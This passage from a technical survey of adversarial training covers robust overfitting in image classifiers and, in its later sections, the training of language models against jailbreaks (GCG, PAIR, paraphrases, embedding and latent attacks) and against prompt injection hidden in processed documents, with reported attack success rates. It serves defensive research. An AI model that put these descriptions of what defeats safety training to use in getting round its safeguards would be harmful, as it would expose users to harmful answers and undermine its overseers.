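| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 37.3% | 14.5% |
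| ImageNet, 76/255 Euclidean | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The ImageNet runs started from networks that others had already trained for robustness, so these large falls show how much extra training can harm a robust model. Standard training rarely has this problem, and developers routinely train large networks for as long as they can.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting because the training attack still works. The network becomes more robust on the images it trains on, but this does not carry over to new ones. A larger network doesn't prevent the problem. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, wider networks reached a higher peak robustness on new images, but then declined.

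When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually or in smaller steps, robustness still declined, though more smoothly, and its peak was lower than with a single sudden drop in the learning rate. The developer therefore needs the sudden drop to reach the highest robustness, and has to stop training soon afterwards to keep it.

To find that moment without looking at the test set, they held out 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint that was most robust on them. On an 18-layer network, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting and tuned the settings for each, including cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

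| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these gave a better final network than early stopping alone. Only the extra images, which a standard classifier had labelled, clearly improved results when combined with early stopping. With these images, robust accuracy varied so much between epochs (a standard deviation of 4.3 points) that choosing the checkpoint still mattered.

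### Replacing one training example

One theory of robust overfitting is based on comparing two hypothetical networks, trained with the same random choices on datasets that differ in a single example. If the distance between their final weights is always small, the trained network cannot depend much on any one example, so its loss on the training data must be close to its loss on new data. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights never has a norm above G, the expected gap between these two losses is at most G times the expected distance.

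Hardt, Recht and Singer bounded this distance in 2016 for losses that are convex and smooth in the weights. With a small enough learning rate η, two runs that take a step on the same example never move further apart. They can separate only when SGD draws the replaced example, which happens in about T/n of T steps with n training examples. Each such step adds at most 2ηG, so the distance is at most

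2ηGT/n

This goes to zero as the dataset grows.

The argument fails at a kink. In Cevher's example, the worst-case loss is |θ|. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on this loss moves one run from θ = 0.01 to −0.09 and the other from −0.01 to 0.09. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18, even though both runs use the same data in that step. For convex losses, each such step can increase the squared distance by at most 4η²G², so over T steps the kinks can add up to 2ηG√T to the distance.

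*Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proved that some losses cause a separation of order η√T. This term is smaller when there are few steps, because the two runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example. Once the number of steps reaches the number of examples, the term no longer depends on n. For 50,000 examples and ten passes of one example per step, √T is about 707 and T/n is 10. The term from the kinks is therefore about 70 times the term that depends on T/n, and more data would not reduce it at the same T.

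In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng constructed an example to prove that adversarial training meets these conditions even when the ordinary loss is smooth. They point out that when the network fits an image almost perfectly, the loss hardly changes with the input, so no direction of attack stands out and a tiny change in the weights can redirect the attack. Such close fits should become more common late in training.

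In theory, training for n² steps at a learning rate of n^(−3/2) makes both the optimisation error and the instability small. For n = 50,000 images, that means 2.5 billion steps at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁷, which Xing and colleagues call impractical. They propose adding a little random noise to the weights and inputs before each attack, which makes training unlikely to land near a kink.

Their bound does not depend on the perturbation budget, so it predicts the same instability for a negligible budget as for a large one. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, fixed this using the limit on gradient jumps from Liu and colleagues. For convex losses, they bound the gap between test and training loss by

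(2G L_θδ ε + 2G²/n) ηT

When ε is zero, this is the bound for standard training. They also show that for some losses the distance between the two runs grows at least as fast as εη√T.

This gives a reason to stop early. More steps bring the training loss closer to its minimum, with an error of about D²/(ηT) if the weights start at a distance D from the best ones. Adding this error to the gap and minimising over T gives

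T\* = D / (η √(2G L_θδ ε + 2G²/n))

In standard training, the best number of steps grows with √n, so a developer with a lot of data can train for a very long time. But in adversarial training, the term with ε limits the best number of steps regardless of how much data there is.

Xiao and colleagues tested different budgets on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.01. Robust accuracy on test images fell during training, and it fell faster with larger budgets, which is consistent with the bound. Robust overfitting therefore does not require a drop in the learning rate.

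### What the bounds leave unexplained

The bounds explain less well when the fall happens. They grow with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, so about 95% of the sum had accumulated by epoch 100. The bound therefore grew fastest while test robustness was still improving, and robust accuracy began to fall at roughly epoch 100, when the bound's growth slowed.

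The assumptions are also far from practice. A deep network's loss is not convex in the weights, and the version of the bound for non-convex losses requires the learning rate to shrink as 1/t from the start. Even in the convex case, there is a gap between the known bounds, since the upper bound grows with T and the lower bound with √T. Xiao and colleagues observed a rate closer to T for small budgets and closer to √T for large ones, and left the reason to future work.

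*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) also points out that stability in this sense doesn't depend on what the data look like, because it is defined over the worst possible pair of datasets. This may be why the theory's upper bound stays high even with extra data. Half a million additional images helped both Rice and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues more than any other change they made. The bound is consistent with this result but doesn't explain it.

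A more recent analysis, *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD. When one pixel's gradient changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the attack moves that pixel the other way, so two almost identical networks can train on quite different images. The sign function can't be the only cause, because PGD for a Euclidean budget normally follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting there too, though it was milder on CIFAR-10. The stability analysis also extends to a wide family of attacks similar to PGD, which may include this one.

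### Sharp minima and weight perturbation

Another explanation is the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights move a little. The loss on new images is slightly different, so at a sharp minimum it may be much higher for the same weights. Liu and colleagues measured the strongest curvatures around trained networks and found sharper minima with larger budgets.

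Sharpness is an unreliable measure by itself. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every prediction unchanged but changes how steeply the loss rises for a given movement of the weights. An intervention that makes the minimum flatter is a better test of whether flatness affects robustness.

Wu, Xia and Wang introduced such a method in 2020, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). It adds a second attack, this time on the weights:

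min over θ of max over v of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

The weight perturbation v is limited in proportion to the size of each layer's weights, which solves the rescaling problem. In each iteration, the developer attacks the images, takes a gradient step on the weights to raise the loss, and computes the weight gradient at the perturbed weights. The developer then applies that gradient to the original weights. A sharp minimum is a poor solution to this optimisation problem because a small v can raise the loss a lot.

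Dabouei and colleagues compared TRADES with and without AWP on 18-layer networks. They used ordinary SGD with momentum and limited v to 0.5% of the weights.

| Dataset | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, with AWP | Late fall, TRADES | Late fall, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.85% | 50.12% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.93% | 28.43% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10.95% | 13.09% | 14.8% | 10.7% |

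AWP improved robustness on all three datasets, so flatness, or something that comes with it, seems to help. But AWP removed less than a third of the late fall in robustness. On CIFAR-10, replacing PGD training with TRADES had already reduced the fall from 13.2% to 5.9%, a much larger reduction than AWP then added. Sharp minima can therefore only be part of the explanation.

Combining AWP with ENGM on a wide residual network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.17% to 57.45%. The gains partly add up, so the two methods probably don't correct exactly the same problem.

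### Memorised hard examples

The network may also overfit because some training images are too hard. An attacker with a large budget can hide most of what identifies an unusual image, and the network can then fit that image only by memorising details that don't occur in others. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studies this possibility.

The timing of the late fall in robustness is consistent with memorisation, because at a high learning rate the updates are too coarse for the model to memorise individual images, but it can do so once the rate drops. ENGM gives some indirect support, since it limits the influence of images with large gradients and also reduces the late fall. When Dabouei and colleagues tightened the limit α, the fall shrank further, although a very tight limit also lowered accuracy.

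But giving every image's gradient the same length hardly reduced the fall, even though it also reduces the influence of the images with the longest gradients. This may be because it also lengthens the tiny gradients of images that the network already fits, so the network keeps adjusting to its training set. A more direct test would be to remove the hard images, or stop training on them after the learning rate drops, and measure how much the late fall changes.

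Another possible cause is the loss used in the attack. Robey and colleagues blamed cross-entropy, because training with BETA almost removed the fall in robustness.

### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) connects the fall in robustness to the kind of features the network uses. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help distinguish either from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. The usual training label puts 100% on the correct class, so once the network has few errors left on its training images, it can lower its loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

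To measure this, Wei and colleagues look at the last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds up the results. For each class, they list how much each feature contributes to that class's score, averaged over perturbed test images of the class. They compute the cosine between the lists for two classes. Suppose wheels, a car roof and a cargo bed contribute (2, 1, 0) to the score for cars and (2, 0, 1) to the score for trucks. The cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If the contributions change to (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), it falls to about 0.06.

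In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the sum of the positive cosines rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, and was much lower at the end. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks, datasets and types of budget. They also looked at images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack but the last did not. For one car, the best checkpoint used the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the last used only the curved roof.

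Their account also explains why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies the labels and may give a car a small probability of being a truck, so training puts less pressure on the first network to discard shared features. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% with such labels. With distillation, the sum of the cosines barely changed between the best and last checkpoints.

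This evidence is correlational. A network that memorises its training images would probably also rely on details specific to one class, so the loss of shared features could be a symptom of memorisation. Distillation does not rule this out, because softer labels also discourage the network from fitting each training image exactly. A penalty that preserved the shared features without changing the labels would be a stronger test.

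### Weight decay, batches and normalisation

Adversarial training is sensitive to weight decay, the penalty on squared weights. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reported that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, enough to hide the benefit of a new training method. Many developers set weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁴. In tests by Rice and colleagues, stronger weight decay reduced robust overfitting, but no value removed it without making the network too constrained to fit the data well.

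Part of the sensitivity to weight decay may come from its link with the learning rate. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, so doubling the weights that feed into it leaves the network's predictions unchanged but halves the gradient. The same learning rate then changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which makes each step relatively larger, so changing it also changes the effective learning rate. Dabouei and colleagues found that ENGM was much less sensitive to weight decay than ordinary SGD, and suggest that strong weight decay normally helps keep a few images with large gradients from dominating the updates.

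Batch size and learning rate also need to change together. The random part of a weight update is proportional to η/√K, where η is the learning rate and K is the number of images in the minibatch, so quadrupling K halves it. This may explain why Li, Liang and colleagues found that either a larger minibatch or a lower learning rate removed gradient masking in TRADES. Larger minibatches also mean fewer updates per epoch. To compensate, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* recommends raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

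The developer must choose which of batch normalisation's two modes to use during the attack. In training mode, it uses the averages of the current minibatch, so perturbing one image also slightly changes the network's output for all the others. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages, so the network stays fixed during each attack, as it would after training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that evaluation mode gave higher clean accuracy and about the same robustness.

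### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging is one of the most effective changes to the outer optimisation and takes almost no extra computation. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes PGD training with and without it on three datasets.

| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 82.36% | 44.33% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 57.62% | 21.44% | 26.90% |
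| Tiny ImageNet | 51.37% | 48.07% | 17.04% | 19.77% |

On CIFAR-10, averaging added 6.2 points of robust accuracy and lengthened training by about 1%. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since the gain was almost the same under PGD-10. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so averaging also improves on early stopping.

How much averaging helps is less certain. In the controlled comparison by Gowal and colleagues, it added only 1.4 points. If the plain PGD runs lacked label smoothing as well as averaging, some of the 6.2 points came from the smoothing. The two studies also used different learning-rate schedules, and averaging should help more when the best unaveraged checkpoint comes from a period with a high learning rate.

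Stability theory gives one reason why weight averaging should work. Xiao and colleagues prove that using the average of all the weights visited during training halves their bound on the gap between training and test loss. If two runs move apart at a steady rate, the distance between their averages is half the distance between their final weights. But the average in the benchmark mostly reflects recent weights. With a decay rate of 0.9995 and an update after every minibatch, it lags about 2,000 updates behind the current weights in a run of about 38,000, so the same argument would reduce the bound by only about 5%.

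A more likely reason that averaging the weights helps is that the gradients jump. At a high learning rate, SGD moves back and forth across kinks, and the average of its positions lies close to the minimum. For example, on the loss |θ| with a learning rate of 0.1, SGD can alternate between 0.05 and −0.05, which average to the minimum at 0. Dropping the learning rate also brings the weights closer to the minimum, but then lets the network overfit its training images. Averaging can give much of the benefit of the drop while the learning rate is still high. In one-step training, however, the weights can drift steadily in a harmful direction, and the average eventually follows them.

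## What changes when the model trained is a language model?

Adversarial training on images relies on changing each pixel slightly, which is impossible with words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector, its embedding. The gradient gives a direction in which to move an embedding, but the result usually doesn't match any token. Developers can therefore either search over real text, which takes far more computation, or run a gradient attack on the embeddings or internal activations, which produces inputs that no user could type.

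### The inner problem over text

Suppose the attacker may add 20 tokens to a request, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible additions, and the loss does not vary smoothly from one to the next. A strong search has to run the model on many candidates for every training example.

It is also unclear which changes to the text to allow. A small ε keeps a photograph recognisable, but no similar limit works for a sentence, because adding "not" can reverse its meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing every word. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that safety training does not even require the meaning to stay the same, because a model should avoid harmful answers whatever prompt elicits them.

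Most methods use some version of an objective that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a harmful request x, let h be a harmful answer and r a refusal. The two problems are

attacker: δ\* = the δ in S that makes ln p(h | x + δ) as high as possible

trainer: min over θ of E[ ln p(h | x + δ\*) − ln p(r | x + δ\*) ] − E[ ln p(y | x) ]

The last average is over ordinary conversations with good answers y. Without it, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. As in Robey and colleagues' bilevel formulation, the attacker and the trainer have different objectives.

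R2D2, the method Mazeika and colleagues proposed, searches over real tokens with an attack called GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that R2D2's five attack steps require 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes through the model for each adversarial example.

### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced this search with a gradient attack on the embeddings. In their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attack may move each token's embedding by a small Euclidean distance, which was 7.5% of the average embedding length for one of their models. The attack takes ten steps, so each adversarial example needs ten forward and ten backward passes. A full run of CAT took 234,000 passes, about 700 times fewer than R2D2.

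A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer by a fixed margin relative to the original model's preference, which discourages large changes in behaviour.

The table shows some of the results. GCG and PAIR are attacks that use real text, and PAIR's prompts are readable. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of ten.

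| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

Robustness to embedding attacks clearly carried over to GCG. With CAT, the gain in robustness to PAIR depended on the model. The two models in the table gained little or nothing, but PAIR's success rate fell from 87.5% to 10% on Zephyr-7B and from 27.5% to 15% on Gemma, a smaller model. The test used 40 harmful requests, so even a measured rate of 0% is consistent with a true success rate of about 7%. Fine-tuning two models with the CAPO loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, which shows that the gain came from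 the perturbations.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. They conclude that embedding attacks, which take less compute, can be a reliable proxy for GCG. But judging by their p-value of 0.0075, they computed the correlation from only four models, all of them versions of Gemma.

Training with a one-step attack protected against GCG about as well as training with a ten-step attack, but reduced usefulness slightly more. GCG was the only attack tested, so this result doesn't rule out the catastrophic overfitting seen in image classifiers.

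A model trained on real tokens with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands.

### Attacking the internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden-layer activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so an attack there may trigger a failure without anyone finding the input that would cause it. The attacker can also create activations that no real input produces.

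Their untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct output without aiming for a particular wrong one. They tested it by perturbing layer 3 of 24 in a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. On adversarial examples written by people, LAT improved the overall trade-off between clean and robust performance by only 1.1% more than an embedding attack did.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. With p now computed from the perturbed activations, the two losses are

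attacker: −ln p(h) − ln(1 − p(r))

trainer: −ln p(r) − ln(1 − p(h)) + a penalty for changes on ordinary requests

The attacker perturbs four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of each perturbation. Training against this attack combined with an embedding attack took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The difference in GPU-hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many, probably because GPUs can evaluate many of GCG's candidates in parallel.

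The attack that worked best against the original Llama 3 8B succeeded 48.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after LAT. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after LAT. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. An untargeted version of LAT was about as robust against most attacks but much less robust against two of them.

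These success rates depend heavily on which grader judges the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used two automatic graders, and PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 8.9% under one and 54.0% under the other. Comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable within a paper than across papers.

### Combining real text with embedding attacks

In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány and colleagues start the embedding attack from a paraphrase of the harmful request instead of from the request itself:

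x′ + δ, where x′ is a paraphrase of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A language model can generate the paraphrases with little compute, and the gradient attack then searches the space around them. Training uses the plain request instead of a paraphrase in a fixed share of minibatches. The outer loss is the same as for CAT, and the running time is similar.

The next table gives their results for Zephyr-7B. The "any attack" column counts a request as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeded. XSTest consists of harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones.

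| Training attack | Paraphrase attack | GCG | Any attack | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases or embeddings | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

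Training on one kind of real-text attack mainly protected the model against that kind. Alternating between paraphrases and embedding attacks achieved most of MixAT's robustness, but the resulting model refused far more harmless questions than one trained with MixAT. Adding GCG examples increased the compute needed for training about eightfold.

MixAT reduced usefulness more on Llama 3 8B, where the share of XSTest questions answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0%. On the same test, a published Llama 3 model trained with LAT answered 63.6%. That score is much lower than the 99.8% Sheshadri and colleagues measured on their own harmless requests, so the choice of harmless questions matters as much as the choice of grader.

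Searching over shorter suffixes also saves computation. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that training on suffixes of length about √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M, up to constant factors. Defending against suffixes four times as long would then require training on suffixes only twice as long. The theory concerns a simplified model of how transformers learn from examples in their prompt, but experiments with GCG on five real language models support it.

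*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a similar simplified model, with an added embedding layer, to explain why training on perturbed embeddings can help against attacks made of real text. It also derives an extra penalty that improves the training. Other work keeps the continuous attack and changes other parts of the procedure. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder adversarial examples more weight in the outer loss, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes training more efficient by learning only a small low-rank change to the model.

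### Robustness that came from miscalibration

The overconfidence that made DDi's text classifier look robust can also arise without any adversarial training. Raina and colleagues produced it deliberately by dividing a classifier's scores sᵢ by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

p(c) = exp(s_c/T) / Σ exp(sᵢ/T)

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 1.0. If replacing a word cuts this lead to 0.8, the correct class's probability at T = 1 falls from 73% to 69%, so the attacker can see that the replacement helped. At T = 0.05, dividing the logits by T makes the lead go from 20 to 16, and the probability falls by only about one ten-millionth.

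On film reviews, making the classifier overconfident in this way raised its accuracy under the word-replacing attack TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. Clean accuracy stayed at 89.0% because dividing by T doesn't change any predictions.

Attacking a rescaled copy of the model, as they had done with DDi, brought accuracy back to 17.8%. They chose the copy's temperature to make its probabilities fit the labels on a separate set of clean examples. This calibration did not work well for a model made extremely underconfident, so they had to search for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often, which takes much more computation.

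Training at a high temperature had a smaller but real benefit. With T = 200, accuracy under TextFooler after calibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Raina and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for the high temperature by pushing the scores of different classes further apart, which an attacker cannot undo by rescaling.

In their experiments, ordinary PGD training on embeddings also made these classifiers only slightly more robust, raising accuracy by 2.1 points under TextFooler and by about six points under two other attacks. The study did not cover generative models, for which one would have to repeat the test using the probabilities of whole answers.

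### How well the robustness carries over to real text

Later tests have found much larger gaps in these defences than the original papers did. Hu and colleagues compared several methods on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. Training on embeddings (CAT), on activations (LAT) or with MixAT combined with GCG reduced GCG's success rate to between 4% and 9%. But natural-sounding prompts, which a separate language model generated to be likely to lead to a given harmful answer, succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT, 94% against LAT and 77% against MixAT.

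Hu and colleagues distinguish two errors. The first is failing to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, which better attacks can reduce. The second comes from training on a small, fixed set of harmful prompts that poorly represents the range of real ones. Even solving the inner maximisation exactly would not remove this second error.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to match a given answer. For each type of harmful request, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model. They then ran CAT on these prompts, limiting the embedding attack only by its number of steps, and penalised changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

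| Training of Llama 3 8B | GCG | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

The model trained on generated prompts alone remained vulnerable to other attacks, so the inner maximisation still matters. The comparison favours DAT, because DAT's clearest advantage over the other methods is against an attack that generates prompts in the same way as its training data. Under GCG and PAIR, DAT was slightly less robust than MixAT on this model.

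*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from training with embedding attacks on a different problem, prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document that the model is processing. Across six versions with five or ten attack steps, injections succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text, and several versions made the model much less capable. But the test used only fixed injections, so it gives little indication of how the embedding-trained models would withstand a determined attacker. The model trained on fixed text did well on the same test, yet an adaptive attack that could try 800 injections per case succeeded against that model in 89.1% of cases.

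Chen and colleagues then returned to searching over real text. For each training example, other language models proposed and scored 240 injections, and training used the most effective one. For the roughly 19,000 examples, this required about 4.6 million trial responses. Running them in parallel kept the time for an 8-billion-parameter model to 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

SecPO also changes the outer loss. A standard preference loss compares the trained model with the original model on the same injected input, which keeps the trained model close to one that follows injected instructions. SecPO instead uses the original model's probabilities for the clean input. CAPO does something similar because Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the original model's input made training unstable.

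With both changes, three adaptive attacks that were not used in training succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, down from 89.6% against the earlier defence. The model averaged 47.5% on six tests of usefulness, compared with 46.9% for the undefended model. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain to each change. With the search already in place, the new loss cut success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

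They reused the injections found for this model to train a larger one with 27 billion parameters, without any new search. The average attack success rate on the larger model fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. So the search doesn't always have to be repeated as the weights change, or even run on the model being trained. Injections tailored to the larger model might have made it more robust, though.

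## What does adversarial training fail to protect against, however well it is optimised?

Better attacks and schedules bring SGD closer to the lowest worst-case loss on the training images, but a model that reached this minimum exactly could still be easy to fool. The minimum may be high because the network is too small, and even a low loss on the training images may not carry over to new ones. The loss also doesn't measure robustness to perturbations outside the attack model.

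### Networks that are too small

The lowest attainable worst-case loss depends on the network's architecture. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of networks on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and each later network was twice the size of the one before. Small networks learned to classify the digits with standard training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label.

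Ignoring the image can be the correct solution to the min-max problem. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image, and no attack can raise it. If the most robust useful classifier that a small network can represent has a worst-case loss of 2.5, ignoring the image gives a lower loss. Larger networks can represent more complicated boundaries that stay further from the images, and the loss on PGD examples fell as Mądry and colleagues increased network size. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.7% to 45.8%.

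However, poor optimisation also causes some networks to predict a single class. Liu and colleagues made MNIST training work at more learning rates by raising the budget gradually. If a network still predicts a single class when trained this way, the more likely cause is that it is too small.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a theoretical reason why robustness needs large networks. About n parameters are enough to fit n training examples. But if the labels contain some noise and the inputs have d dimensions, a network with p parameters that fits the examples closely must have a steepness of at least about √(nd/p), where steepness is the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input. Halving this lower limit takes four times as many parameters, and making it independent of n and d takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000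 training images of 3,072 numbers each, nd is about 154 million. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are roughly this large, but the match may be a coincidence, because natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem also gives only a minimum size, so a large network can still be steep.

### More data than clean accuracy needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and the two classes have opposite means.

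Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 5. The learner multiplies each training input x by its label y, averages the results over the n training examples, and uses this average as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5/√n. This noise largely cancels when the classifier sums the 10,000 weighted features of a new input, so even one training example gives high clean accuracy.

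An attacker prevents the errors from cancelling, because a per-pixel attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε Σ|wᵢ|, and the absolute values add up whatever the signs of the errors. With n = 1, the average margin is about 10,000 and Σ|wᵢ| is about 40,700, so a budget of 0.5 lowers the margin by more than 20,000. The table gives approximate results for a typical training set.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
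|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 29% |
| 9 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

With d features, each with standard deviation σ, the average margin is about d. When noise dominates the weights, the attack subtracts about 0.8εdσ/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The learner therefore needs n to be at least of order ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about as fast as it can grow while one example is still enough for clean accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows as ε²√d.

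They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/ln d examples, ignoring constant factors, any learned classifier's robust accuracy is close to 50% or below. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. A better optimiser cannot make up for this shortage of data.

The result depends on the data distribution, and real images are not Gaussian. Schmidt and colleagues give a second model, in which every feature is based on a value of +1 or −1. There, a single example is also enough for robustness if the classifier first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values. MNIST is similar, since most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. Rounding does not help in the same way on CIFAR-10, which may be why extra images helped so much in the tests by Gowal and colleagues.

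### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a classifier that is less accurate under attack than one from standard training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this for a linear classifier in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. In their data model, one feature always reveals the class and the rest are noise. The attacker may change only the informative feature, and never by enough to reverse its sign. A classifier that relied on this feature alone would therefore be perfectly robust.

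Suppose the informative feature is +5 or −5 and the attacker can change it by 2. There are 10,000 noise features, each with a standard deviation of 1, but only 100 training examples. Each example's noise is a vector of length about 100, nearly at right angles to the others. Training can therefore separate the examples by their noise alone, with a margin of about 100/√100 = 10.

The linear classifier with the largest margin weights the signal and the noise in proportion to the margin each offers, here 5 to 10. Adversarial training reduces the signal's margin to 3 without changing the noise's, so the classifier relies more on the noise, which is useless on new examples.

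| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| Adversarial | 93.3% | 81.6% |

With 2,500 examples, a classifier can get a margin of only about 2 from the noise, and both classifiers are almost perfectly robust. Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal on small sets of real images, using attacks that cover part of an object or corrupt the picture. These attacks are visible and remove information about the class, so the result doesn't imply that training with a small per-pixel budget does similar harm.

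### The conflict with clean accuracy

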